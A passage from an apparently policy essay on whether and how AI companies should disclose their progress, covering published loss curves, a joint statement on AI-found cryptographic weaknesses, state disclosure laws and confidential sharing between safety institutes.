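Anthropic was under other pressures too, and might eventually have published its curve anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had called on Anthropic to publish its own scores, and quoted the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" The companies had also been discussing ways to slow down for some time. *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, in The Information, reported that Altman had already taken employees through three proposals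 under discussion in the industry. Neither curve is evidence that either company has slowed down.

Kaplan accepts that loss is a good research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Companies could also game a cap on loss, and it would encourage them to shift effort to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's curve supports the first objection. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores, so most of the progress between them must have come from later training.

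Loss is also hard to compare between companies because they use different data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 260. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other splits it into 104, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is about 12.2, so it wrongly appears much worse.

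The two companies' curves use incompatible scales, which makes it harder to set a common limit but may make publication safer. Each company can see how fast the other is improving but not who is ahead, so the curves are less likely to reveal the sort of close race that worries Emery-Xu and colleagues. A common scale would make limits easier to enforce, but it would also make it easier to measure the lead. OpenAI's curve already gives competitors useful information, because it includes an unreleased model that does better than GPT-6.2.

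### Telling the government first

The day after Kaplan's article, Anthropic and OpenAI made a more guarded disclosure. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said that the public faced no immediate threat.

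Pachocki and Kaplan published numbers that are useful mainly for comparison, whereas details of these weaknesses could help an attacker. Both companies had also made such a discovery, so neither would learn from the joint statement that it had fallen behind on this problem, though they may have learned that they are close. In Ding's model, the rival hurries when it learns that it has fallen behind.

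The companies kept the methods secret but could not have kept the discovery secret for long. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Foreign governments now know that there is something to find and AI can find it. A vaguer hint than this helped start OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. It is too early to know how other governments or companies will respond.

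Two American state laws also combine public and private disclosure, with published frameworks and incident reports to officials, though they concern safety more than progress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing serious risks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks too and report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires a company to publish its loss curve or disclose how much of its research is done by AI.

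### Who should be told

OpenAI's September report argues that citizens cannot have a real say in how AI develops unless they know what is happening inside the companies, and that information about particular risks and incidents isn't enough. OpenAI wants the law to require it and its competitors to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without people. A legal duty would also deal with the problem that companies disclosing voluntarily can publish the figures that suit them and stop when the figures become awkward.

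The strongest objection to publishing AI progress is that rivals read the reports too. Pachocki concedes this, and a legal duty to publish might make the problem worse, as compulsory warnings do in Ding's model. Publishing might still be worth the risk if it leads governments to impose limits on everybody, but the case for it is much weaker if it only informs competitors.

A confidential report can warn the people who need to act without informing every competitor. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should tell similar institutes abroad. She asks whether the information is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones.

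| Share with other institutes? | Examples |
|---|---|
| By default | Standards for testing and managing risk, definitions of an AI incident, testing software |
| Case by case | Early safety research, forecasts of capability, test results after a model's release |
| Not by default | Test results before a model's release, security incidents at AI companies, model weights |

Thurnherr worries mainly about leaks and lost trust. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and companies with no legal duty to share may stop telling even their own government's institute. But she would withhold pre-release test results, and so deny other governments the earliest warning.

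Confidential sharing can sometimes extend to rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, which it could do without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think that methods of verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, may be similarly suitable. Other safety work is riskier to share because it also improves performance. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers makes them both better behaved and more useful.

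A more serious objection to confidential reporting is that the government receiving the report may itself be in the AI race. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so it has reason both to fix new weaknesses and to exploit them. Neither the public nor foreign governments can see which it chooses, and foreign governments may assume the worst. Carnegie and Carson's reason for keeping violations quiet does not apply here, because no agreed rule yet limits how capable AI may become.

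Alongside its public measurements, Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor the published figures. Ding similarly recommends that an outside body hold confidential records of companies' test results, because published warnings cannot reveal findings that companies kept to themselves.

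A system that combines public and private disclosure can fail if companies keep all the embarrassing material private. The public would then see only reassuring charts and have to trust evaluators to object if something were wrong. Anthropic's plan is also voluntary, and evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise it. A law requiring both the records and the access could solve much of this problem, but only for companies within the enacting government's reach.

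On this evidence, the combination is the best of the three for most information about progress. The public needs trends and totals, which help a rival less than technical details do, while evaluators and governments need enough detail to tell whether the trends are reported honestly. The hardest cases are when one sentence reveals the important part, such as the news that AI can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

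### What carries over from crises

Hostile statements, domestic pressure and noise, the three dangers that pessimists see in a crisis, all appear in AI rivalry, but not equally.

Of the arguments about transparency in crises, the one about noise applies best to AI disclosures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger, the condition under which Fearon expected bargaining to fail. DeepSeek's training cost and the Navier–Stokes rumour both misled people who were paying close attention. Unlike in a crisis, though, there is usually time to check. Investors who misunderstood DeepSeek's costs could correct the mistake over the following weeks.

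The evidence on hostile statements is more mixed, partly because leaders make many of them without help from the press. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is "leading China, and all others". Newspapers did not need to seek out an unauthorised speaker to find those statements. Coverage can still sharpen a rivalry. For example, Landymore's article on the two companies' calls for restraint calls Amodei Altman's "arch nemesis".

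The effect of domestic pressure depends on what the public wants. A president who has promised to stay ahead of China would find it awkward to accept a pause that let China catch up, much as leaders in Fearon's account find it hard to back down from a threat. Nobody has yet tested how much political damage accepting such a pause would do. Public pressure on AI companies has also favoured openness, since Anthropic's critics wanted it to match OpenAI's disclosure.

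Official statements that cite the other country's visible progress are better evidence of how leaders justify policies than of what causes them. Trump's "wake-up call" referred directly to DeepSeek, but the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence in 2024, before R1 existed. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must face up to its gaps in basic theory and key technologies. He did not name the United States or any American model, though his listeners would have known which country was ahead. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would be surprising if American announcements alone were enough to make it race.

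Rendall and colleagues also warn that progress could become so fast that one state fears its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Leaders might then have days to decide whether to attack, with no reliable way to tell whether their fear was justified. By that point the technology race would have become an international crisis, and officials would no longer have weeks to find out that a rumour was wrong.
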